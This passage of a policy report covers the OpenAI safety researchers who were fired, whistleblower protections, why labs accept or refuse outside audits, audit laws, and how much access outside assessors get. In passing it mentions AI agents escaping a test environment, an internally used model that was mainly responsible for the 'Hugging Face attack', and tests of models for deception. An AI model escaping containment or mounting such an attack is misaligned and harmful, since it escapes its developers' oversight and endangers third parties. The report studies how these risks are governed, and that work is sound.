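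OpenAI disputes this version. Its research leaders said in a 9 October statement, reproduced by The Indian Express (2026), that the three had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". They said the investigation had also found a "significant breach of trust" beyond what the researchers had described, and that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told NPR that the three had violated policies more than once and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. It told the Wall Street Journal that Signal was not an approved channel, but that its use was not the only reason for the dismissals. It also told the newspaper that it had no problem with Wang's email access in itself.

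The day before that statement, the researchers published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership. Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they said they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and that the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They asked the company to keep its promise to embed outside assessors, to preserve the ability to monitor its models, and to let safety staff keep talking openly with outside experts. They also asked for clear rules for such contacts, "so that no one has to guess where the shifting lines now are".

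OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the letter's recommendations. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, pointed out that the company would have said so whether or not it was sincere. But one of the researchers' fears, that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to drop METR, has not come true so far. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other assessors, as Mowshowitz reported in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

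The public still does not know what information OpenAI thinks the three mishandled, who received it, or who spoke to The Information. The deleted messages make this harder to settle, because neither OpenAI nor the researchers can use them to show whether there was a leak. The House Democrats asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them.

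The firings could also have resulted from a flawed investigation, rather than retaliation or a real leak. Balesni said part of him hoped the cause was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026) argues that OpenAI contradicted itself by promising to share information with evaluators and then reportedly firing researchers for allegedly doing so. Koch and his co-authors help AI whistleblowers, so they are not neutral. The promise and the dismissals would be compatible if the researchers had passed on something OpenAI never agreed to share, such as the design of Astra, but OpenAI has published no evidence that they did.

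In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, and that OpenAI fired him for taking security concerns to the board. Two such cases could point to a habit of punishing critics. Another possible explanation is that safety researchers talk to outsiders more than other staff do, and so more often break confidentiality rules or appear to break them.

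### Would a just culture have fired them?

James Reason recommended distinguishing an honest mistake from reckless conduct by asking whether a colleague with similar training would have done the same thing in the same position. If so, the fault probably lies in the rules or working habits, and punishing one person will not correct it.

Korbak says people across Silicon Valley treat disappearing messages as basic good security. If many of his colleagues also used them, firing him for it would be unjust. Firing him would be fairer if OpenAI had told him to keep his contacts with METR on company systems and he had ignored the instruction. Wang says she made a mistake and reported it immediately, which is almost exactly what a just culture should protect. But she says OpenAI accused her of repeated access, which would be harder to excuse than a single mistake.

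Balesni's case depends on who decides what is secret. OpenAI's promise to be "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes should have protected him if he removed what he thought was sensitive and misjudged a detail. But few companies would have kept him on if he knowingly passed on the design of an unreleased model.

OpenAI has secrets worth protecting. If a rival learned how to build a more powerful but less readable model, it might do so and spread the danger the three were warning about. Spying is also a realistic worry. The Free Press Journal notes that the dismissals came weeks after the arrest of a man accused of bugging discussions in an OpenAI meeting room. Even Anthropic, which has promised METR "employee-like access", tells its staff not to share model designs with METR.

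The three researchers say OpenAI gave them no written explanation. A company may have good reasons to keep an employee's conduct from the public, but it has much less reason to keep the details from the employee. If the three do not know exactly which rule they broke, their colleagues are unlikely to know either, and the cautious ones may avoid outside assessors altogether. Wang worries that staff "will be too afraid to tell the auditors what's really going on". Korbak says former colleagues have told him they are afraid. He has an obvious interest in the dispute, but an anonymous survey run by someone outside the company could check his claim. Even if the dismissals were fully justified, staff might be just as afraid, because they have no way of knowing that.

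### Speaking publicly, or leaving

Some staff have tried to influence the whole industry instead of reporting a particular fault. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face attack, employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to slow down the most advanced AI development so that safety research could catch up. Wang, who coined the term "pacing", put the number of signatories at 1,386, including herself, and guessed that they made up 8–10% of all staff at the leading labs.

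Employees who sign a letter with hundreds of others have some protection, since a lab could not easily fire them all at once. But an auditor can learn from such a letter only that many staff are worried, not where to look. She also learns little about the 90% or so who did not sign, since some may disagree with the letter and others may have been afraid to sign.

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September, days after METR published its report on the attack. He warned publicly that some AI researchers saw a meaningful chance of their products wiping out humanity, and the warning spread widely online. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Altman then endorsed the idea of pacing, although the attack had already given them reason to. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that Coxon pledged in November to donate his equity, which makes it harder to claim that he spoke out for money.

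Public objections can work partly because labs compete for talent. Wiblin's *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* argues that companies fear their staff will decide they work for "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire people. This gives the most power to researchers whom a lab would struggle to replace. But resigning has a downside for safety, because the person who leaves no longer sees what happens inside, and the lab loses someone who might have objected next time.

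### What the law protects

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, was written for developers of the most capable AI models. The EU's general whistleblower directive, which has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026, may protect staff in Europe. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI make further promises. The table compares the three.

| Rule | Whom it protects | What they can report | To whom |
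|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and covered colleagues who can investigate or correct the problem |
| EU directive | Workers, including contractors and former staff | Breaches of EU law, including the AI Act | The employer, the authorities and, in limited cases, the public |
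| EU code | Workers at companies that signed its safety chapter | Systemic risks from the company's models | The competent authorities |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control. The tester who found the monitoring switched off might struggle to show a danger that large. But the Act also requires large developers to follow their published safety frameworks, so she could report a breach if her lab had promised monitoring in its framework, though staff at labs that promise less have fewer breaches to report.

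The Act gives employees stronger protection once a case reaches court. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired her anyway. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally pass reports to directors and officers every quarter.

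SB 53 protects disclosures only to listed recipients, who do not include outside assessors or journalists. If OpenAI fired Korbak for what he told METR, the Act would probably not help him, even if he had been describing a catastrophic risk. He would have a better case if he could show that OpenAI fired him for concerns he had raised with his managers. A product manager who found the same problem might have no protection under the Act at all, because assessing such risks is not her job.

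These protections may not last. Wiblin reports that Anthropic has been circulating a draft federal bill that would override most of the main state AI laws, including California's. The final wording would determine whether the whistleblower section survived.

The EU code covers culture in more detail than SB 53. One of its measures commits companies to promoting a "healthy risk culture" and gives seven examples of indicators. Leaders should explain the safety framework to staff and allow them to challenge decisions about risk. People who assess risks should have enough independence and the right incentives to discourage excessive risk-taking. In anonymous surveys, staff should report that they feel comfortable raising concerns, know where to take them and understand the framework. Staff should actually use the internal channels, and the company should act on what they report. It should also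 remind staff of its whistleblower policy every year and not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks and reasonably believes it is true.

The systemic risks named in the code are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains this measure, and Meta refused to sign.

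The indicators for surveys and for the use of reporting channels are the most useful, because they require evidence of how staff behave and what they think. The results still need careful interpretation, because a low number of reports can mean that staff are afraid to file them, and a company that runs its own survey can choose the questions.

### What the labs promise their staff

OpenAI published a separate policy on raising concerns in October 2024, a few months after its exit agreements became public. The policy forbids retaliation, offers an anonymous hotline and recognises staff's right to go to government agencies. The dispute over the October 2026 dismissals is partly about whether OpenAI kept such promises, so the policy's text is weak evidence of how safe it is for staff to raise concerns.

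Anthropic put its main promises in its safety framework. The 2024 version gave staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the framework, and complaints about the executive in charge of the framework could go to the board. It also promised that non-disparagement terms would not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. Anthropic had used such terms in some earlier agreements, and said in 2024 that it would not enforce them against people who raised safety concerns.

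xAI's 2025 framework promises protection to employees who tell government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The word "imminent" could exclude a great deal, such as a test that staff skipped on a model due for release in six months. Google DeepMind and Meta have relied mainly on company-wide codes of conduct, which forbid retaliation but cover everything from bribery to harassment and say little about when a worry about a model counts as a valid report.

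These policies predate the embedded assessors of late 2026, and the researchers' letter suggests that OpenAI's staff still did not know how much they were allowed to tell one. Anthropic's rule for METR is easier to follow because staff should share information unless it falls into a listed category, and an engineer can check the list before she speaks. An OpenAI engineer must find out whether she is on the approved list before speaking to Apollo. If she is not, OpenAI will learn of the conversation before it properly begins.

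## Why would a lab accept or refuse an outside audit?

A lab's decision to accept or refuse an outside audit may reflect its culture, meaning what its people believe and are used to doing, or its incentives, meaning what its managers expect to gain or lose. It can be unclear which explanation applies. For example, a lab may limit what its staff can tell an assessor out of a habit of secrecy, or because its managers have worked out how much a leak would harm it.

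Why labs refuse audits matters to anyone who wants more of them. If labs refuse because audits are expensive, a law or a big customer can give them a financial reason to accept. If their staff think outsiders have nothing to teach them, a law may force them to accept an audit, but they may still ignore the auditor's report.

### Beliefs and habits

A lab may accept an outside audit because its managers believe that outsiders find problems insiders miss. The nuclear advisers who defined safety culture in 1991 recommended inviting outside scrutiny partly for this reason. Managers who believe this would choose assessors likely to disagree with them, and would want the findings even if nobody else saw them.

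Pride in expertise makes a lab less willing to accept an outside audit. Metcalf and colleagues studied ethics staff in Silicon Valley, where people in the industry commonly believed that the most talented should decide. Engineers at an AI lab may likewise doubt that an outside auditor could understand a model that few people have worked on. They may be right about some technical questions, but an auditor can find out whether a test took place before the launch without knowing how to train a model.

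Secrecy can also become a habit. Labs have real secrets, and the simplest rule to teach new staff is to tell outsiders nothing. After a few years, staff may apply the rule to things no rival could use, such as the date of the last safety drill.

Incentives can change these habits. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, hope that regularly reporting safety information would strengthen the industry's safety culture, and quote the view that it "builds a norm of admitting mistakes". A lab might start reporting because a law required it and continue because its staff had come to find it normal. This is plausible, since Schein thought a group's deepest assumptions begin as practices that worked, but Kolt and colleagues did not test their proposal on any lab.

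### What a lab stands to gain or lose

An audit can bring in money. A bank choosing between two models can't easily judge which lab is more careful, so a good report from a respected auditor might decide which one it picks. Investors may want similar reassurance before a company sells shares to the public, as OpenAI has been preparing to do. A good report may also help a lab recruit researchers who worry about safety.

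An audit could raise or lower a lab's legal liability. A lab that had passed one could tell a court that it had taken reasonable care. But an audit also leaves a written record. If the auditor warned that a test environment could reach the internet, and the lab's agents later escaped through that gap, lawyers for anyone harmed would ask for the report. A cautious company lawyer might prefer to have no report, although the lab would then be less likely to fix the fault.

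Protecting trade secrets is probably the most easily justified reason to refuse an outside audit. Kolt and colleagues note that a technique for making a model behave well can be both a safety measure and part of the model's capabilities, so it is unclear who should hear about it. They propose that developers give details of their training methods only to governments, but share information about risks and safeguards with independent experts and other developers as well. Only developers that contributed information would receive any, which would give labs a selfish reason to take part, since they could learn from their rivals' near misses.

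Security is a related worry. If an auditor copied a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, onto her own computers, thieves would have a second place to steal them from. But much of an audit consists of reading documents and interviewing people, which she can do without access to the weights.

Competition law matters more for agreements between labs than for a single audit. If five labs agreed to release nothing until a common auditor approved it, a regulator might ask whether they were protecting the public or avoiding competition. An auditor with several clients could also reveal one lab's launch dates to another. Neither problem is a good reason for a lab to refuse a single auditor who keeps its information confidential.

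Delay may be the largest cost of an outside audit. If a new model would earn $10 million a day, a lab would lose or postpone $210 million of revenue during a three-week review before launch, and a rival might launch first. A yearly audit of the company's procedures avoids this cost because launches can go ahead while the auditors work, but that also makes the audit less likely to stop a dangerous launch.

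### What outsiders should conclude from silence

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately argued in 1981 that a seller will often reveal the quality of its product even if no law requires it, because buyers will assume the worst if it stays silent. To apply their argument to audits, suppose that labs A, B and C have safety qualities of 90, 60 and 30. Each lab knows its own quality and can prove it at no cost by publishing an audit. Outsiders know the three figures but not which lab has which, so they assume a silent lab's quality is the average for all the labs they expect to stay silent.

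If all three labs stay silent, each gets credit for the average quality, 60. Lab A can raise its credit to 90 by publishing its audit. Outsiders then know that the silent labs are B and C, whose average is 45. Lab B, whose quality is 60, now gains 15 by publishing. That leaves only C, and outsiders can infer that its quality is 30 without seeing an audit.

If an audit costs 20 in the same units, Lab A still publishes, because 90 − 20 = 70 is better than the 60 it would get if everyone stayed silent. Lab B would get 60 − 20 = 40 by publishing and 45 by staying silent, so it stays silent, and outsiders can't tell it from Lab C. When audits are expensive, a lab's silence is therefore weak evidence that it is dangerous, because a fairly careful lab may have decided that the audit wasn't worth the money.

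If an audit costs 35, the result depends on what outsiders expect. If they expect A to publish, a silent lab gets credit for only 45, so A publishes and is left with 55 after paying for the audit. If they expect every lab to stay silent, A gets 60 by staying silent, which is more than the 55 it would get by publishing. Either expectation would turn out to be correct. A norm that careful labs have audits could therefore change what labs do, even if the cost of an audit stayed the same.

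The argument also fails if outsiders can't judge the evidence. If C can publish a report that looks as reassuring as A's, readers learn nothing from either report, and A has no reason to pay for one. Safety frameworks have a similar problem, since NVIDIA earned a high score for risk culture by describing good practices. An auditor helps only if readers trust her and know what standard she used.

Outsiders may also not know whether any evidence exists. Suppose that publishing is free again, but each lab has only a 50% chance of having a finished audit. A and B publish if they have one, and C never does. A silent lab could then be C, or it could be A or B with nothing to publish. The first possibility is twice as likely as either of the others, so the average quality of a silent lab is

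(0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 60 + 1 × 30) / (0.5 + 0.5 + 1) = 52.5

Outsiders credit lab C with 52.5 instead of 30 because they can't distinguish it from labs that have no audit report to publish. If labs had to announce when they hired an auditor, outsiders would at least know when a report should exist.

The most doubtful assumption is that a lab's customers reward safety at all. Much of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people who never bought it, and a customer may care more about price and speed. If each point of safety quality were worth only a quarter as much to the lab, A could gain only 15 by publishing, even if outsiders assumed that a silent lab was as bad as C. Publishing would cost 20, so no lab would do it.

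### What changes when audits are compulsory

The table shows what each lab is left with after paying for any audit, in the simple version of the model where outsiders can judge the evidence and care about it.

| Lab | Free and voluntary | Cost of 20, voluntary | Cost of 20, compulsory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (quality 90) | 90 | 70 | 70 |
| B (quality 60) | 60 | 45 | 40 |
| C (quality 30) | 30 | 45 | 10 |

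A law requiring audits would make no difference to lab A, cost B a little and cost C a great deal. On these figures, C, the least careful lab, would have the strongest reason to lobby against the law, although B would also oppose it. The labs together would lose 40, the price of two extra audits, so the case for the law depends on benefits to other people. Customers could choose more safely, and C would have a reason to improve. While C remains unaudited, raising its quality from 30 to 60 would earn it no extra credit, because nobody could see the change.

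This holds only if the audit measures how safe a lab is. Most of the new laws are about something narrower.

| Rule | Whom it covers | When | What outsiders examine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | From 1 January 2028 | Whether the lab follows the Act and its own safety framework |
| California SB 813 | Auditors who want the state's recognition | State criteria due by 1 January 2028 | AI risks, for labs that choose an audit |
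| California AB 1405 | Anyone who sells certain AI audits | From 1 January 2029 | No audit required |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers above two levels of revenue and spending | Compliance audits from a year after enactment | Compliance and, for the largest labs, whether safeguards are adequate |
| EU code of practice | Companies that signed its safety chapter | Published in July 2025 | Systemic risks from a model |

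### Illinois

Illinois became the first US state to require independent audits of the largest AI developers when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. The law, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, if the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must hire an auditor every year, starting in 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify, whichever is later.

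The auditor checks whether the lab has published a safety framework that covers the required subjects, followed it, and reported what the law requires. The auditor must also assess the lab's internal controls, including whether the senior staff responsible have enough authority. But the audit does not test whether the framework is good enough, so a lab can still make compliance easier by promising less.

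A lab can pay its auditors, but the fee cannot depend on the result, and neither side can have a financial interest in the other. The lab has to show them everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of what it has published. To protect secrets, it can make them work on its premises and restrict their notes. These rules address many of the objections about trade secrets and security, although auditors who can't keep notes may struggle to defend their findings later.

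Within 30 days of receiving the report, the lab must publish a summary and a copy of the report with any redactions that secrecy or security requires. It sends the same redacted copy to the state. The lab has to explain the redactions as far as it can, but readers still can't tell whether a missing paragraph contains a trade secret or an embarrassing finding.

The penalty for skipping an audit is at most $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. A thorough audit of a large lab could cost more, so the fine alone may not persuade a lab that cares only about money. But a lab that openly broke the law might also lose customers.

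The bill's history gives some evidence about motives. According to Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*, lawmakers amended it in response to concerns from Anthropic, Senate Republicans, a group called Secure AI and the state's emergency agency. They clarified who could be an auditor, what the audit should include and how to protect proprietary information, and moved the start from 2027 to 2028. These changes are consistent with labs responding to incentives, but a lab whose managers wanted a useful audit would also care who carried it out.

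OpenAI endorsed the approach shared by the California, New York and Illinois laws as the basis for a de facto national standard, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. A company that sells in every state has good reason to prefer one set of rules to fifty. A lab may also be more willing to accept an audit if its rivals must have one too, because those rivals can't save time or money by refusing.

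### California

California's SB 813, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires a state agency to develop criteria for recognising "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Developers do not have to hire one or undergo an audit, according to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

An outside audit may affect a lab's incentives mainly through the courts. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system to a recognised standard is relevant to the case but does not settle it. A lab could use a good audit in its defence, but not a bad one. This may increase demand for audits, but only among labs that expect lawsuits.

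AB 1405, which became law on the same day, regulates the auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public register by 1 January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may sell the AI audits that the law covers. Auditors must avoid relationships that could reasonably be expected to impair their independence, and cannot seek or accept a job with a company while auditing it. The public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from the register. If these rules work, outsiders will have more reason to trust a favorable report, so a careful lab will gain more from receiving one.

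### The federal bill and the European code

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, would require a yearly audit of whether a "large" developer follows its own framework. A developer would count as large if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A lab that earned $100 million a year and spent $1 billion would meet this bill's threshold but be too small for the Illinois law.

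"Very large" developers, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years, would also need a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department to continually assess whether their safeguards were adequate. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that this verifier could see unredacted records at any time. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model. Developers that broke these rules could pay up to $1 million per violation per day.

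Safeguards would count as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a verifier expected $200 billion of benefits and a 5% chance of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The expected loss would be $50 billion, so on a simple reading the model would pass. Many people would reject that trade-off, especially those who would suffer the disaster without sharing in the benefits.

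Daniel King, a researcher at the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, supports the bill because licensed verifiers could update their methods as technology changes, whereas a technical standard written into law would soon be out of date. The bill also gives verifiers a reason to be strict. A verifier would lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had identified the fault and recommended a suitable remedy that the developer failed to carry out. Some verifiers might protect themselves by listing every conceivable fault, which would make the serious ones harder to find.

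As introduced, the bill would stop states, including Illinois, from imposing their own audit duties on developers. On 19 November 2026 Trahan published an outline that would keep state laws with stronger protections, but no new bill text had followed a week later (Broadband Breakfast, *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill*, 2026). In early December there was still no comprehensive federal AI law (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). A lab might therefore support the bill because it wants stricter audits or because it wants to replace the state laws.

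Companies that sign the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice promise to test their models for systemic risks and to have qualified independent evaluators test them too. They can skip the independent tests if the model is about as safe as one already assessed, or safer, or if they searched early and could not find a qualified evaluator. The second exception is reasonable while there are few qualified evaluators, but it gives a reluctant lab an excuse. The tests mostly cover models, so a lab could satisfy this part of the code without letting an outsider examine how it decides whether to launch.

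### How to tell culture from incentives

The most useful evidence about a lab's motives would be a case where it accepted an audit it could easily have refused. Suppose no law required the audit, no customer or investor had asked for it, and the lab had agreed never to advertise the result. If managers still paid for it and gave the auditor unrestricted access, they probably believed the auditor could find something they had missed. They might also be preparing for a future law or lawsuit, so it would help to know whether they acted on findings that no court or regulator was likely to see.

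The timing of an audit agreement reveals less about a lab's motives when several pressures arrive together. OpenAI had already promised to embed outside assessors when it signed agreements with four of them on 16 November 2026, the day California sued it. The timing suggests an attempt to improve its reputation, but it can't show whether managers expected to learn anything from the assessments.

Refusals can be informative too. An auditor whom a lab turns away, citing trade secrets, could offer to work on its premises, take no notes away and look only at records of safety drills and launch decisions. A lab worried about secrets should then become more willing, while one that refused for other reasons, such as habit or something to hide, would probably find a new objection. In the worked example, lab B should publish its audit if the cost falls from 20 to 10, because publishing would leave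 it with 50 instead of 45. If a real lab in that position still refused, pride or habit would become a better explanation, provided the estimate of its costs was right.

Researchers would need to write down these predictions before seeing what the lab did. Otherwise someone could explain almost any decision by its effect on the lab's long-term reputation. Researchers would also need to test them soon, because from January 2028 Illinois law will require the largest labs it covers to accept yearly audits. After that, only what these labs allow beyond the legal minimum will reveal much about their culture.

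## How much have outside assessors been allowed to see?

Until the Illinois audits begin in 2028, each American lab largely decides what outsiders can see. "Independent assessment" can mean anything from four days with a model to several years inside a company, so a scale is useful for comparing the arrangements.

### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify. The higher levels require more time, deeper access and more independent auditors.

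| Level | Time | What auditors can see | Independence | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | The model, through an interface; an organisation chart; the company's written statements | Standard disclosure of conflicts of interest | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 (moderate) | Months at least | Samples of training and test logs, decision records, past incidents, staff from several departments | Waiting periods for people moving between lab and auditor; several sources of income | $1 million or more |
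| 3 (high) | Several years | Any system or decision, all relevant staff, internal messages about safety | Payment from someone other than the lab | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 (very high) | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records and inspections at short notice | Several teams, chosen independently | Several million dollars a year |

At level 1, auditors rely mostly on what the company tells them. They might discover that a model can write working attack code, or that a policy plainly contradicts the company's own documents, but they would not find out if staff were ignoring the policy.

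At level 2, auditors check the company's statements against records and interviews and repeat some of its tests. They can find sloppy work, but only where they look, and they still assume that nobody is deliberately deceiving them. If a lab skipped a required test before two of its last 20 releases and the auditors examine five at random, they have a 45% chance of picking at least one of the two.

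Level 3 auditors would follow major decisions as they happened and would probably catch most concealment. Level 4 is for cases where each side expects the other to cheat, such as a safety agreement between the United States and China.

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most capable models, and level 2 soon for the leading companies. In January 2026 they considered level 1 the highest anyone had reached, level 3 very difficult and level 4 infeasible. More than 40 people worked on the proposal, and several of them belong to METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which carry out assessments and would benefit from demand for deeper ones. This is a reason to treat the recommendations with some caution, but the scale is still a convenient way to describe what an auditor saw.

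### What an audit of culture would need

Brundage and colleagues list a safety culture assessment only at level 3. But auditors could begin one at level 2, where they interview staff about how the lab makes decisions in practice and compare the answers with its policy. Schein recommended looking for the same kind of conflict between policy and practice.

The auditors would first need confidential interviews with people they had chosen themselves. Suppose 30 of a lab's 3,000 employees know that the team skipped a test before a release. If the auditors interviewed 20 employees at random, they would have an 18% chance of reaching at least one of the 30. If they used launch records to find the 100 people who worked on the release, including all 30 who knew, 20 interviews would almost certainly reach one. If they could interview only people on a company-approved list that left out all 30, they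 would reach none of them, however many interviews they held.

Assessors would also need internal messages, because people's memories of a decision change once they know how it turned out. Messages from June 2026, for example, might show whether OpenAI's on-call staff knew about the earlier escape when they let the evaluation continue. Minutes of release decisions would show what launch date the managers had in mind and which test results they had seen.

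Records of overruled objections might be the most revealing. An auditor could pick ten and find out who objected, who answered, what happened to the launch, and whether the objector still works there. A lab with no such records after a dozen launches probably has a problem, since it is unlikely that nobody ever disagreed.

Internal messages also contain product plans and private matters, so a lab could reasonably ask auditors to search them on its premises using safety-related terms.

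Wasil, Clymer and colleagues (2024) propose in *Affirmative safety* that developers of high-risk AI should have to show regulators that they keep risks below set limits. As part of that case, a lab could have to provide evidence of its safety culture or score well enough in an independent assessment. Their model is the IAEA's visiting teams of nuclear experts, who watch people work, read documents, interview and survey staff, and examine the organisation's past decisions.

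The proposal puts the burden of proof on the people who want to go ahead, which is where Thiokol's engineers thought it belonged. Its weak point is the scores. Morrow and colleagues found no established score that separates healthy cultures from unhealthy ones, even in the nuclear industry, and a pass mark would give managers a reason to coach their staff. A regulator would do better to ask for the records and interviews than for a score.

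### What outsiders saw before September 2026

Most outside work has been testing models shortly before release. According to OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let outsiders test early versions of its models since GPT-4. The GPT-5 tests covered deception, cyberattacks, laboratory planning and long tasks done without supervision.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests come too late and cover too little. A model can do harm inside the company long before its release, and much of the risk depends on how staff monitor and restrict it. The Hugging Face attack supports this argument. The model mainly responsible was one OpenAI used only internally, so testers who saw only the public product could not have caught it.

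Outside assessors also get little time. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, five business days with Astra before the public release, but SecureBio got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit the time it had, and published the terms so that readers could judge the result.

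METR came closer to examining whole companies in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Participating developers gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited text of the models' reasoning, and told it how they used and monitored AI inside the company. METR plans to repeat the exercise periodically instead of waiting for a launch. But the companies supplied much of the evidence on monitoring and approved which non-public details METR could publish. On the scale above, this was a thorough level 1 assessment with some features of level 2.

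Individual researchers have sometimes seen more. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Supporting External Safety Research* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research employee-level access. His case shows that a lab can give this access to someone it trusts, though he was one researcher working on his own project rather than an auditor.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gave outsiders an unusually close look at a serious incident. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that two METR researchers and Greenblatt worked on OpenAI's premises, at first for only two days, and that OpenAI invited them back twice, for a total of six days. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which gives the magazine an interest in the matter, but these facts are easy to check.

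Three people working eight hours a day for six days would have roughly seven minutes for each of the 1,200 or so agents on the message board. The investigators therefore had AI agents do much of the analysis, and acknowledged in their report that these AI agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Greenblatt wrote afterwards that their output was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand.

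More days on site would have helped, but even 60 days would have allowed only about 70 minutes per agent. Investigators of large incidents will probably have to rely on AI for some of the reading, so they also need time to check samples of its work by hand.

The three outside assessors saw raw evidence that outsiders normally don't see, and the public learned a great deal from it. Explaining why OpenAI's staff let the evaluation continue was not the assessors' task, and would also have required them to question the people on call and read their messages to managers.

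METR has since begun to investigate Anthropic's incidents too, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. METR's proposed method for such investigations includes interviewing employees and studying the agents' records and the training that might have encouraged their behaviour.

### The promises of September

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for embedded assessors as the first step towards slowing AI development to a safer pace. Anthropic promised them access comparable to an employee's. Sam Altman promised the same at OpenAI on 12 September.

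Anthropic soon named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded assessor, with Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leading the work. The assessors are supposed to be able to watch training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and uses its models. This is the deepest access any lab has offered to an outside organisation. If Anthropic honours the offer fully, the access could reach level 2 and parts of level 3.

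Accenture's independence is much weaker. Anthropic pays it directly for the work, and the two companies already had a joint business group to sell Anthropic's tools to other companies, part of a partnership they announced in December 2025. If Accenture published a damaging report, it could hurt its own sales. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

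There are sensible reasons to choose a large firm like Accenture, which can supply more staff than a small nonprofit and has a reputation with other clients to protect. Anthropic concedes that nobody has settled the standards for access, reporting and funding, and it is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would fund their own work. Those pilots would be a useful check if the nonprofits examined some of the same questions as Accenture.

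On 18 September, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published their own terms in the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the leaders of several assessors. They set five conditions:

1. Assessors should control what they write, have no other significant business with the lab, and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
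2. Each lab should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree.
3. Assessors should be able to speak directly to the board and publish their findings, after a time-limited process to remove only sensitive details.
4. Labs should not punish assessors for unwelcome findings, and assessors' funding should be secure enough to survive a dispute.
5. Assessors should have the same access as the lab's own senior risk staff, including private conversations with employees.

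Accenture's arrangement conflicts with the first condition because Accenture has other business with Anthropic. The fourth condition is the hardest to meet, because a lab that promises not to sue an assessor can still choose a different one next time, and nobody outside would know why.

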